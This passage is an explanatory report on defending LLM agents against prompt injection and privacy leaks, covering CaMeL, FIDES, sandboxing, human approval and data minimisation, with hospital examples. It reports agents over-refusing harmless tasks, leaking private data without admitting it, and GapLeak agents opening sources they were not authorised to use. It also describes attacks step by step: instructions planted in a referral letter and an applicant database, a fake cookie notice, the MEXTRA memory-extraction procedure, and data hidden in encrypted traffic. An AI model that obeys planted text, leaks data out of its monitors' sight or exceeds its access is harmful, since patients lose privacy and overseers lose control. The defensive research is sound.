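These limits usually make an agent less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises designs by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. These designs improve security by preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

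### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates planning a task from reading untrusted text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explain the steps.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no documents, emails or tool results. It writes a short program for the whole task in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
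2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results, which the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a date.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags.
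5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags. The policy allows the call, refuses it or refers it to the user.

Suppose a family doctor has referred a patient to a hospital. A clerk asks the hospital's agent to send the patient's test results to the doctor, using the address in the referral letter. But an attacker has broken into the doctor's email and added a paragraph to the letter. The paragraph tells the reader to send the patient's full record to an outside address, and also gives a false new address for the doctor. The planning model has seen only the clerk's request, and it writes this program:

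```
letter  = get_referral_letter(patient)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the doctor's email address", letter)
results = get_test_results(patient)
send_email(to=address, attachment=results)
```

The instruction to send the full record has no effect, because the quarantined model that reads it has no email tool and no line of the program fetches the full record.

The false address gets further, because the quarantined model may well return it and the program then tries to send the results there. But the interpreter has tagged the address as coming from the letter, and the results as readable only by hospital staff and the doctor's practice. The hospital's policy allows results to go only to authorised readers at addresses in its own directory, so the interpreter blocks the email or refers it to the clerk. The clerk can then phone the practice on the number the hospital already has.

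Without the tags, the attacker would have received the results. In 2023, Willison proposed a design with a planning model and a quarantined model, but Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a false address could still redirect a document in that design. However, if the practice really has changed its address, the policy will delay a legitimate email until someone updates the directory.

### How FIDES uses labels

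*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every input is trusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result.

The table shows how this could work if a nurse asks the agent to summarise a patient's letter and test results for Dr Patel.

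| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letter | Untrusted | Nurse, Dr Patel, records office |
| Test results | Trusted | Nurse, Dr Patel, laboratory |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Nurse, Dr Patel |

CaMeL fixes its program in advance, whereas the planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time. FIDES stores untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool or a quarantined model without reading them. If the planning model opens a variable, FIDES treats everything that model decides afterwards as untrusted.

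Suppose the hospital has two rules for email. The agent must choose the action and the recipient before it reads anything untrusted, and it may send only what the recipient is allowed to read.

- **Permitted:** The agent has a quarantined model write the summary and sends it to Dr Patel without opening it. The nurse named the recipient, and Dr Patel may read both sources. The summary itself can be untrusted, because the rules restrict only who receives it.
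- **Blocked:** The agent opens the letter and tries to email the summary to an address it finds there. This breaks both rules, since the agent chose the recipient after reading untrusted text, and the person at that address is not an authorised reader.

For tasks that depend on a document's contents, FIDES also lets the planning model ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the letter requests an urgent appointment. The policy can then allow the planning model to act on the answer. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but cannot use it to pass along a new instruction, because the answer can only be yes or no.

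### Security, completed tasks and cost

Both designs stopped the attacks in their main tests. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. An unprotected agent carried out 152 attacks, while FIDES with its policies switched off carried out 21. With the policies on, the benchmark counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and concluded that none was real.

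The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it. The middle column shows results for a simpler agent that follows similar policies but does not hide untrusted text in variables.

| Simulated setting | No protection | Policies only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
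| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across all 97 tasks, this comes to about 52% for FIDES and 82% without protection. Hiding untrusted text helped in every setting except travel, where the policies rarely blocked anything and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, which was better at reasoning, FIDES scored 68% in that setting, up from 41%.

CaMeL's original results with GPT-4o were similar. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks and let no attacks through. In the paper's own test, an unprotected agent completed 83.0% of tasks. But during attacks, the unprotected agent completed only 50.0%, while CaMeL completed 54.5%. How much CaMeL reduces task completion therefore depends on how often attackers try.

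Two later tests of CaMeL also found no successful attacks with its policies on, but it completed fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a newer design that keeps the usual step-by-step loop, and reports that this design completed 59 of 97 tasks, compared with 29 for an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks, about half as many as with its policies off. This drop is probably due to the tasks as well as any flaws in the code, since many of the banking tasks require the agent to act on a file that anyone could have altered.

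CaMeL also uses more tokens than an unprotected agent, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that the median task needed about 2.8 times as many, but their data imply 1.8 times as many input tokens and 2.2 times as many output tokens. The averages are higher, at 3.6 and 6.1 times, because a few tasks used far more than the rest.

Agents lose less usefulness under CaMeL when they run on stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

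Stronger models also resist more attacks without added defences, which makes CaMeL's benefit harder to measure. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, none of 949 attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. An organisation could reasonably ask whether CaMeL is still worth its drawbacks. The best argument for it is that these attacks were fixed. An attacker who adapts can reword a message until it gets past a filter, but rewording cannot add a line to a program that CaMeL has already written.

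### Teams of agents and whole plans

That guarantee covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the orchestrator safely handled this text as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

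To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues split each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model can read, and data from tools, which the model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that includes tool data. In the adapted AgentDojo test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the two-part messages. The two-part messages reduced task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on the maintenance tasks.

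Another 2026 successor, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. Suppose a security office's agent has to investigate an alert and then disconnect the affected computer, and disconnecting it requires the incident team's approval. If the program contains no approval step, CaMeL may run a long investigation before the policy blocks the disconnection. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and tests whether any path breaks the rule. If one does, the planning model receives that path as feedback and can repair the program.

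This also allows rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close or escalate every incident it opens. But CaMeLoT simplifies loops when it maps the program, so it may reject some safe plans. It also can't check anything that depends on data the agent hasn't read yet, so CaMeL's checks still have to run during the task.

### What these designs do not prevent

An attacker can still put false facts, such as a wrong figure for the supplier's coating charge, into data the agent is allowed to use. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person.

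Garby and colleagues found this limit in tests of their own agent, RANDORI. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. RANDORI could complete such tasks only because it can mark untrusted data as trusted when the task requires it. Without this ability, it blocked the attack but also failed to make some legitimate payments.

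False information can also influence which part of a fixed program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it must plan for anything that might appear there, including cookie notices. The researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent followed its own plan for closing such notices, clicked the fake one and opened the attacker's website. Even without attacks, the design retained at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models.

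Policies can also be wrong. If a hospital labels everything in its document store as trusted, that includes the scanned referral letter, and FIDES will let the agent act on it. Someone also has to decide who may read each type of record and update those decisions when staff change jobs. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

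The code that enforces a correct policy may also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as confidential when a confidential test result makes the program change it, but not when the result makes the program leave it unchanged, even though the unchanged value can reveal the result just as well. RANDORI runs on an interpreter whose tracking rules Garby and colleagues proved sound with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof assumes that people have labelled the data correctly.

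Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads are the hardest to protect. Costa and colleagues put about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks in this group, but only 5% of its office tasks. A hospital agent told to "do whatever the discharge letter recommends" cannot plan every step before reading the letter. The hospital can limit the agent to a few actions, such as booking a blood test or a clinic visit. The letter can still determine which of these the agent takes, but it cannot make the agent send a record to a stranger.

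CaMeL and FIDES trust the user and the tool descriptions. A poisoned description would reach the planning model directly, so an organisation still needs to check its tools. A dishonest employee can also ask for harmful actions that the policy allows.

### Isolation and network limits

Isolation restricts which computers, files and networks an agent can reach, regardless of its model's output. Podala Narasimha proposes a detailed design for agents that help manage a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers on which the Kubernetes software starts, stops and updates programs. The design sets four main limits, on the assumption that the attacker fully controls the agent.

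- Any code that the agent writes runs in a sandbox, a temporary workspace separated from the rest of the computer. The sandbox contains no digital keys, and the system deletes it after the session.
- The network blocks every connection by default. The agent can reach only its model, a gateway to its tools and the service that looks up internet addresses.
- The agent has no direct connection to the cluster's controls. It sends requests through the gateway, which checks the details of each one, and separate tool servers hold the keys.
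- The controls themselves refuse certain requests from agents, such as deleting a program or shutting down every copy of it. This works even if an attacker steals a key and bypasses the gateway.

Podala Narasimha also recommends limits on how often an agent can act and how much it can spend. If the scheduling agent from the first section could make only 20 bookings an hour, an attacker would need much longer to fill the laboratory's calendar with fake patients.

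The design has no measured results, so nobody knows how many attacks it would stop or how much it would slow an agent down. Most of its parts are established security tools, which is a reason for some confidence. But the parts have to work together, and one forgotten network rule could reopen a route for stolen data.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an outside company hosts the model, a hijacked agent can hide data in its encrypted traffic to that company, even when the network rules are correct. The attacker would still need a way to collect the data, for example by making the agent use the attacker's account with the company. A hospital can make this harder by having its gateway, not the agent, hold the account key and add it to each request.

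Li and colleagues built AEGIS to detect this kind of misuse on shared research computers. Each agent gets a list of permitted files, connections and tools, and a limit on how much data it can send. If the agent breaks these rules, AEGIS can slow it down, suspend it or end its session. AEGIS detected all four types of attack in the researchers' tests, usually in less than a second. However, the rules alone detected only 75%, and AEGIS needed patterns from known attacks to detect the rest. A new attack might therefore go undetected, and even a short delay may be long enough for a patient's record to leave the network.

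### When a person should approve an action

Asking a person to approve an action is most useful when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. In a hospital, such actions would include sending records to a new recipient, changing a prescription, paying a new account or giving the agent more access. Reading a guideline or drafting a letter rarely needs approval. Podala Narasimha also recommends human approval when an agent would combine untrusted text, sensitive access and outside communication in one session.

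Many agents request approval much more often than this. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, asks users to approve every action that does more than read. Frequent requests can cause approval fatigue, in which people stop checking what they approve. If a clerk approves 40 requests each working day and one request a year is an attack, the clerk would have to spot it among about 10,000 harmless ones.

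There is little direct evidence of approval fatigue with AI agents. Kolluri and colleagues cite studies from 2011 and 2016, which predate agents of this kind. In their own experiments, they count how often an agent has to ask and assume that the person always answers correctly. Fatigue seems likely, but these results don't measure how many bad requests a tired clerk would approve.

Experiments show that labels can greatly reduce the number of approval requests. On AgentDojo, an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed if it had to ask before every consequential action. It needed 32 if it asked only when an action broke a labelling policy, and 19 if it also used FIDES to hide untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues then built PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES that tells the planning model about the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. With the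 newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 75.7%.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action. For example, if a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. This saves nine requests, but a user who misses an instruction planted in the email approves that too. This option is therefore reasonable for a short note that the user will read in full, but not for a 40-page contract.

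The information a person sees when approving an action matters as much as how often the agent asks for approval. An agent's summary can hide the attack, as it did when the water company's agent reported only the cheapest supplier. The approval screen should instead take the recipient, the amount and the source of each value directly from the system's records. In the referral example, the clerk would see that the doctor's address came from the letter and does not match the directory.

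### Making actions reversible

An organisation can ask for fewer approvals if it can undo more of its agents' actions. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents propose changes to a cluster as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes take effect. The system also keeps the earlier version, so staff can undo a change that causes trouble. A hospital could similarly keep old versions of every record an agent edits, and hold a cancelled appointment slot for a day before offering it to someone else.

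Undoing a change helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Restoring the correct dose in a patient's record doesn't help a patient who has already taken the wrong one, so changes to prescriptions still need approval beforehand. Sending personal data outside the hospital also needs prior approval, because the hospital can't undo the disclosure of a test result. If staff have time to check only a few requests a day, they should check prescriptions, payments and outgoing data, and rely on saved earlier versions and delays for routine changes.

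## How agents disclose, retain and reveal personal data

An agent can violate someone's privacy even when nobody has hijacked it. Suppose a patient asks a hospital's agent to tell her employer that she will be away on Thursday, and the agent's email adds that she has an appointment at the epilepsy clinic. Unlike EchoLeak, this disclosure didn't require an attacker's email. The agent had permission to read her record and send email, and it did what she asked, but it also told her employer something she may have wanted to keep private.

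### When a disclosure is appropriate

The hospital can't keep the patient's diagnosis secret from everyone, because a pharmacist needs it to check her medicines. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information preserves privacy when it follows the norms of its setting. Each flow has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the condition of transfer.

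| Part | Flow to the pharmacist | Flow to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Hospital | Hospital |
| Recipient | Pharmacist | Employer |
| Subject | Patient | Patient |
| Type of information | Epilepsy diagnosis | Epilepsy diagnosis |
| Condition of transfer | For checking her medicines, in confidence | None that she agreed to |

Changing only the condition under which information is shared can make a flow appropriate or inappropriate. The hospital may give the patient's diagnosis to her employer if she asks it to explain why she can't drive a company van. If the pharmacist uses the diagnosis to send her advertisements, he breaks the condition under which the hospital shared it.

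Ordinary tool permissions determine whether an agent may send email, but not which facts it may send to a particular person for a particular purpose. Contextual integrity doesn't settle every case either, since norms change and people disagree about them. For example, it may or may not be appropriate to share a woman's diagnosis with the son who manages her appointments, and an agent would often have to ask her.

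Researchers therefore often test a narrower principle, data minimisation, which means collecting, using and keeping only the personal data a task needs. A tester can decide in advance which facts a task needs and then check whether the agent used any others.

### Unneeded details in ordinary work

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents disclose sensitive information unnecessarily when there is no attacker. Agents were given 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each task came with an invented conversation or email thread that contained the facts the agent needed and a sensitive fact it did not.

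In one task, the user asked the agent to comment on a proposed code change, based on a conversation with a colleague. The conversation also mentioned that someone called Rachel would soon be absent. The agent correctly approved the change but mentioned Rachel's absence in its comment. A language model judged whether each action revealed the sensitive fact.

The researchers repeated the tests with privacy instructions, which warned the agent about unneeded data, listed the sensitive categories and gave worked examples.

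| Model | Tasks with a leak | With privacy instructions | Tasks completed, before and after the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1%, 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5%, 41.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0%, 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3%, 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2%, 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0%, 30.9% |

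The instructions helped every model, but agents completed slightly fewer tasks, mostly because they refused harmless requests such as commenting on a post.

Leaks were much more common when the agent had to write at length. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. In a hospital, an agent that drafts referral letters is therefore probably a greater privacy risk than one that picks appointment slots.

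All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the leak rates are weak evidence about current agents. More capable models may judge relevance better, but they may also finish more tasks, which would give them more opportunities to leak.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked five of the models directly whether it would be acceptable to share the sensitive fact. They conclude that this method makes models look more private than they are, but their comparison seems to use the task-completion scores instead of the privacy scores. With the privacy scores, the conclusion clearly holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o gave the private answer 91.5% of the time but behaved privately 63.8% of the time, and the gap for GPT-4o mini was similar. GPT-4 Turbo's two scores were nearly equal, and both Llama models behaved more privately than their answers suggested. Asking a model about privacy is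 therefore an unreliable way to predict its behaviour, and can make it look either more or less private than it is.

### When a form seems to require private data

An outsider can encourage this kind of oversharing without changing the agent's task. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to draft background material for a product offer. The context window contained an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and the agents had to fill in a form with a field for each. A planted memo claimed that the form required these details.

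The memo had six levels of pressure, from no memo to an order, supposedly from a compliance manager, to fill in every field even if another instruction forbade it. The privacy rules had four levels, from no visible rule to an explicit ban that took priority over any memo. Five models each faced all 24 combinations once.

The agents put private details into the form in 60 of the 120 sessions, and those forms contained an average of 3.25 of the four details. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's figure may be too low, because the researchers could recover a completed form from only 14 of its 24 replies.

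Stricter rules reduced leaks, but not equally for every model. Across all five, the leak rate fell from 66.7% with no visible rule to 26.7% with the strictest one. Under that rule, the two DeepSeek models never leaked, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of their 18 sessions.

These results don't show how often agents overshare without being pressed to, because most sessions included a memo and the paper doesn't report the others separately. The researchers captured each form before it was sent, so no data reached an outside company. In a real system, ordinary code could still block the form at that point.

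Users may not notice such a leak, because many programs show them the agent's reply but not the data it passed to a tool. The DeepSeek models leaked data in 26 sessions and never acknowledged in their replies that they were making an exception to a rule, so monitoring only the replies for such admissions would have missed the leaks in all 26.

An agent may also search private data when it lacks a fact it needs. *GapLeak* (2026) found that agents in this situation turned to more sensitive sources that they could reach but were not authorised to use. For example, an agent that finds no phone number on a patient's contact page might open her psychiatric notes to look for one. Manipulated websites then led the agents to disclose what they had gathered. Instructing the agents to use only the necessary sources reduced these disclosures but did not eliminate them, and the agents completed fewer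 tasks.

### Where one message ends up

An agent also copies personal data as it works, even if it never sends anything to the wrong person. For example, a patient might ask to move her morning blood test because her new HIV medicine makes her sick until noon.

1. Her message arrives in the hospital's records program, which would have stored it even without an agent.
2. The agent's software adds the message to the context window and sends the window to the company that hosts the model. It sends the window again at each step, so if the model needs six steps to finish the task, the company receives the message six times.
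3. The agent books an afternoon slot through the laboratory's calendar. If it gives the reason for the change, the calendar's supplier also learns about the medicine.
4. The agent saves a note in its memory that the patient prefers afternoons because of her HIV medicine.
5. The software logs each step so that staff can investigate mistakes. The log may include the message, the calendar request and the note.

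| Copy | Who holds it | What determines how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | Hospital | Rules for medical records |
| Context window | Whoever runs the agent's software | Length of the task, unless the software saves the session |
| Text sent to the model | Model company | Its terms for that product, and any separate agreement with the hospital |
| Calendar entry | Calendar's supplier | Its contract with the hospital |
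| Memory note | Hospital or the agent's supplier | Expiry date, if the note has one, or manual deletion |
| Log | Hospital or a monitoring company | Retention setting for logs |

The six copies have different retention periods. The model company might delete its copy after a month, while the hospital keeps the patient's HIV status in its logs for a year. To tell her how long the information will be kept, the hospital has to check the current terms and settings for every copy and give her the longest period.

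Deleting the original message doesn't delete the agent's memory note about it or the logs that recorded it. The memory note uses different words, so a search for the message's text might miss it. Logs are a harder problem because investigators of a hijacked agent need a detailed record of what it read, but that record is itself a large store of personal data.

The hospital may also be unaware of some copies. In the household-device experiment described earlier, an agent's software passed data to a cloud AI service without notifying anyone.

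### Extracting other people's questions from memory

A note saved in an agent's memory creates a further risk if several people share that memory. An extraction attack reads the records already in a shared memory, whereas memory poisoning adds false ones. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced an extraction attack called MEXTRA and tested it on two GPT-4o agents, one that answered clinicians' questions about health records and one that shopped online. Each agent's memory held 200 earlier questions and the agent's solutions to them.

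1. The attacker, who can only send the agent requests, claims to have lost the earlier example questions and asks for them.
2. The agent retrieves the saved records most similar to this request as examples, four for the health agent and three for the shopping agent.
3. The attacker's request also specifies an output that the agent can produce. The shopping agent can't simply write a reply, so the attacker asks it to type the old questions into the shop's search box.
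4. The attacker rewords the request and repeats it, so that the agent retrieves different records.

With 30 requests, the attack recovered 50 of the 200 questions from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Specifying the output mattered most for the shopping agent, which revealed only six questions when the attack didn't do so. The attack recovered the questions, not the stored solutions, but a clinician's question can contain a patient's condition and treatment.

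The health agent revealed 50 stored questions when it searched its memory by comparing requests character by character, but between 20 and 27 when it compared them by meaning. A larger memory exposed more questions in total but a smaller share of them. With character-by-character comparison, 30 requests recovered 31 questions from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500.

Like memory poisoning, this attack requires that all users share one memory and that the attacker has an account on the same system. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent one user from extracting another's questions this way.

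Giving each user a separate memory would not protect it from the agent's own tools. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes SPORE, an attack that extracts memory records through an outside tool and uses the memory to keep influencing the agent in later sessions. It recovered up to 80.0% of the records when users could trigger it any number of times, and 47.0% with 20 triggers. A hospital with separate memories for each doctor could still lose their contents to a malicious tool supplier.

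### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can learn about a conversation without access to the agent, its memory or the text. Most chatbots send their answers in small pieces as the model produces them. Web encryption hides the words, but each encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a fixed amount, and anyone watching the connection can also see when it arrives. Answers on the same topic tend to produce similar patterns of length and timing. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could record these patterns.

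In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such patterns reveal the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each one 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to recognise the money-laundering traffic and tested them on wordings left out of the training.

The researchers projected the results to a case where only one conversation in about 10,000 is on the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could identify 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of these models, the share was 50%.

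The estimate of no false alarms is uncertain, because even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 4,000. An eavesdropper would then get two or three false alarms for every target conversation, and would identify only one in five of the target conversations. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, also warns that the precision figures are projections and that real traffic may differ. But longer conversations and more training data could make the attack stronger.

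The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or did not reply. All the results above predate the fixes.

OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of an answer to disguise its length, and Mistral does something similar. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means finding every target conversation with no false alarms. Even a reduction this small can matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the 10,000-to-1 projection, several models with unprotected scores of about 90% would have produced mostly false alarms. Microsoft considers the remaining risk too low to be a practical concern.

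In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of running language-model applications and found that only one fully defended against eavesdroppers who reconstruct conversations from network traffic. Their attacker uses the same application as the victim and records the traffic from many known conversations. Language models then reconstruct the victim's conversation from the recorded ones with the most similar traffic. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation. The reconstruction aims for a similar meaning, so it is approximate and may contain errors.

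### Traffic patterns from agents

Agents may reveal more through their network traffic than chatbots do, because searches, pauses for tools and file transfers each leave a different pattern. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a program was right 86.7% of the time when identifying which of 50 agents a person was using.

A record of which agents someone uses can reveal more than any single session. The researchers divided occupations into 12 groups and tried to infer each person's group from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the correct group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This test relied on the participants' stated preferences, so it probably overestimates what an eavesdropper could infer from imperfect traffic data. With the same method, an eavesdropper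 might infer that someone who repeatedly uses a diagnostic agent is ill.

Teams of agents also leave recognisable patterns in their traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud Services*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from teams doing ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis. A program identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. With traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was 66.5–78%, depending on how the team was organised.

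Padding would not fully solve this problem. Without any information about message sizes, the program still reached 54–59% accuracy from the order and timing of messages, compared with 10% for guessing. However, accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers trained the program on teams organised in one way and tested it on teams organised in another. All the agents also used the same small model on the researchers' own server, and the program was given the ten possible tasks in advance, whereas a real eavesdropper would face more varied traffic.

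### How harmless records combine

Together, the websites an agent visits can reveal a user's question even when no single visit would. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied research agents that run on the user's own computer and visit 70–140 sites for each question. Encryption hides the pages, but an internet provider can often see the sites' names. A burst of visits to clinic websites, support forums and medical sites could reveal that someone is seeking reproductive health care.

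The attack recovered more than 73% of the purpose and subject matter of users' questions, by the researchers' own measure. Over several sessions, it inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, such as gender, religion and political views. It remained effective when the researchers hid 40% of the visits. But they assumed that the user had no VPN or similar protection, and some of their data came from invented people.

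A calculation shows why combining weak clues works so well. Suppose one employee in 200 is having chemotherapy, and an employer's agent can read three ordinary records about each employee. One employee's records show a calendar absence every third Tuesday, parking receipts from near a hospital, and a request to work from home after each absence. The first two are each ten times as common among people having chemotherapy as among other staff, and the third is five times as common.

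None of these clues alone raises the probability of chemotherapy above 5%. If the clues are otherwise independent, together they multiply the odds by 500, from 199 to 1 against to about 5 to 2 in favour, or a probability of 72%. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of clues that support the same conclusion.

An agent may infer an employee's illness during ordinary work. A manager might ask it to plan next month's shifts, and it might explain that it has kept an employee's Tuesdays free for cancer treatment. None of the three records it drew on contains a diagnosis, so a rule against sharing medical records would not apply to them. Information-flow control might not prevent the disclosure either, because a manager with a good reason to read all three records could also read whatever the agent infers from them.

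## Protecting personal data when agents are widely deployed

Each privacy protection stops only some kinds of leak. Encryption doesn't help if an agent emails a diagnosis to the wrong person, and even an agent that is careful about what it shares can't stop the model provider from keeping the text it receives. The table matches the main leaks with the measures most likely to help.

| Leak | Main protection | What it leaves open |
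|---|---|---|
| The agent shares details the task doesn't need | Data minimisation | Mistakes about what the task needs |
| The model company or cloud operator can read the text | Local processing or confidential computing | Anything the agent itself sends out |
| A trained model or published statistic reveals one person's data | Differential privacy | Tasks that need one person's actual record |
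| The agent infers something private from ordinary records | Limits on the purposes each record can serve | Inferences from records the task really needs |
| Copies pile up in memory and logs | Redaction, restricted access and short retention | Copies held by other companies |

### Releasing only what the task needs

An agent is most likely to share too much when an outsider presses it for more information. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) proposed deciding what to share before the outsider can say anything. For example, a personal agent that holds its user's full profile and has to book a restaurant table would decide which details to share before contacting the restaurant.

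1. The user states the task.
2. A model called the minimiser reads the task and the full profile. It picks out the user's name, phone number and food allergies.
3. A separate conversation model receives only those facts and talks to the restaurant.
4. If the restaurant wants something beyond the original task, the agent has to ask the user.

The restaurant can't influence the minimiser, and the conversation model can't reveal facts it never received. An ordinary agent has the whole profile in its context window, so an attacker can try to manipulate it into sharing more. In one example, the attacker claims that aliens are invading and that the user's data will help save Earth. An ordinary agent using Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data before the attack, but only 45% after a single manipulative message. AirGapAgent protected 97%.

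Such a crude story would probably fail against current models, so the 45% figure is mainly of historical interest. The design remains more relevant because it doesn't rely on the conversation model detecting the trick. But Bagdasarian and colleagues tested it on tidy profiles of invented people, with one question per conversation. Real records are messier, and a real task can change halfway through.

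AirGapAgent either releases a fact or withholds it. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that can also make facts less precise. For example, a travel company might learn that the user is leaving from the Paris area, but not the user's home address. Another filter keeps persuasive stories from reaching the agent by converting the company's replies into fixed fields, such as price and star rating, and ordinary code checks each field.

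The researchers tested both filters on 864 attacks involving travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5, the success rate fell from 84% to 10% for attacks on privacy, and from 60% to 3% for attempts to manipulate the agent's actions. The fixed fields work only for narrow tasks, because a search assistant has to read whatever a web page contains. A 10% success rate would also be too high for medical records if attackers could try repeatedly.

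*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) applies minimisation later, just before the agent calls a tool. In the paper's main example, a user asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The agent gives the weather service the centre's name and full address, although the service needs only the city.

ToolMinimize scores each private detail by multiplying three numbers:

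- sensitivity, from 1 to 4
- exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement
- necessity, which is 0 if the tool needs the detail and 1 if it doesn't.

The call's privacy exposure is the sum of these scores. Here the centre's name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. ToolMinimize replaces all three with "New York, NY", which reduces the total to 0.

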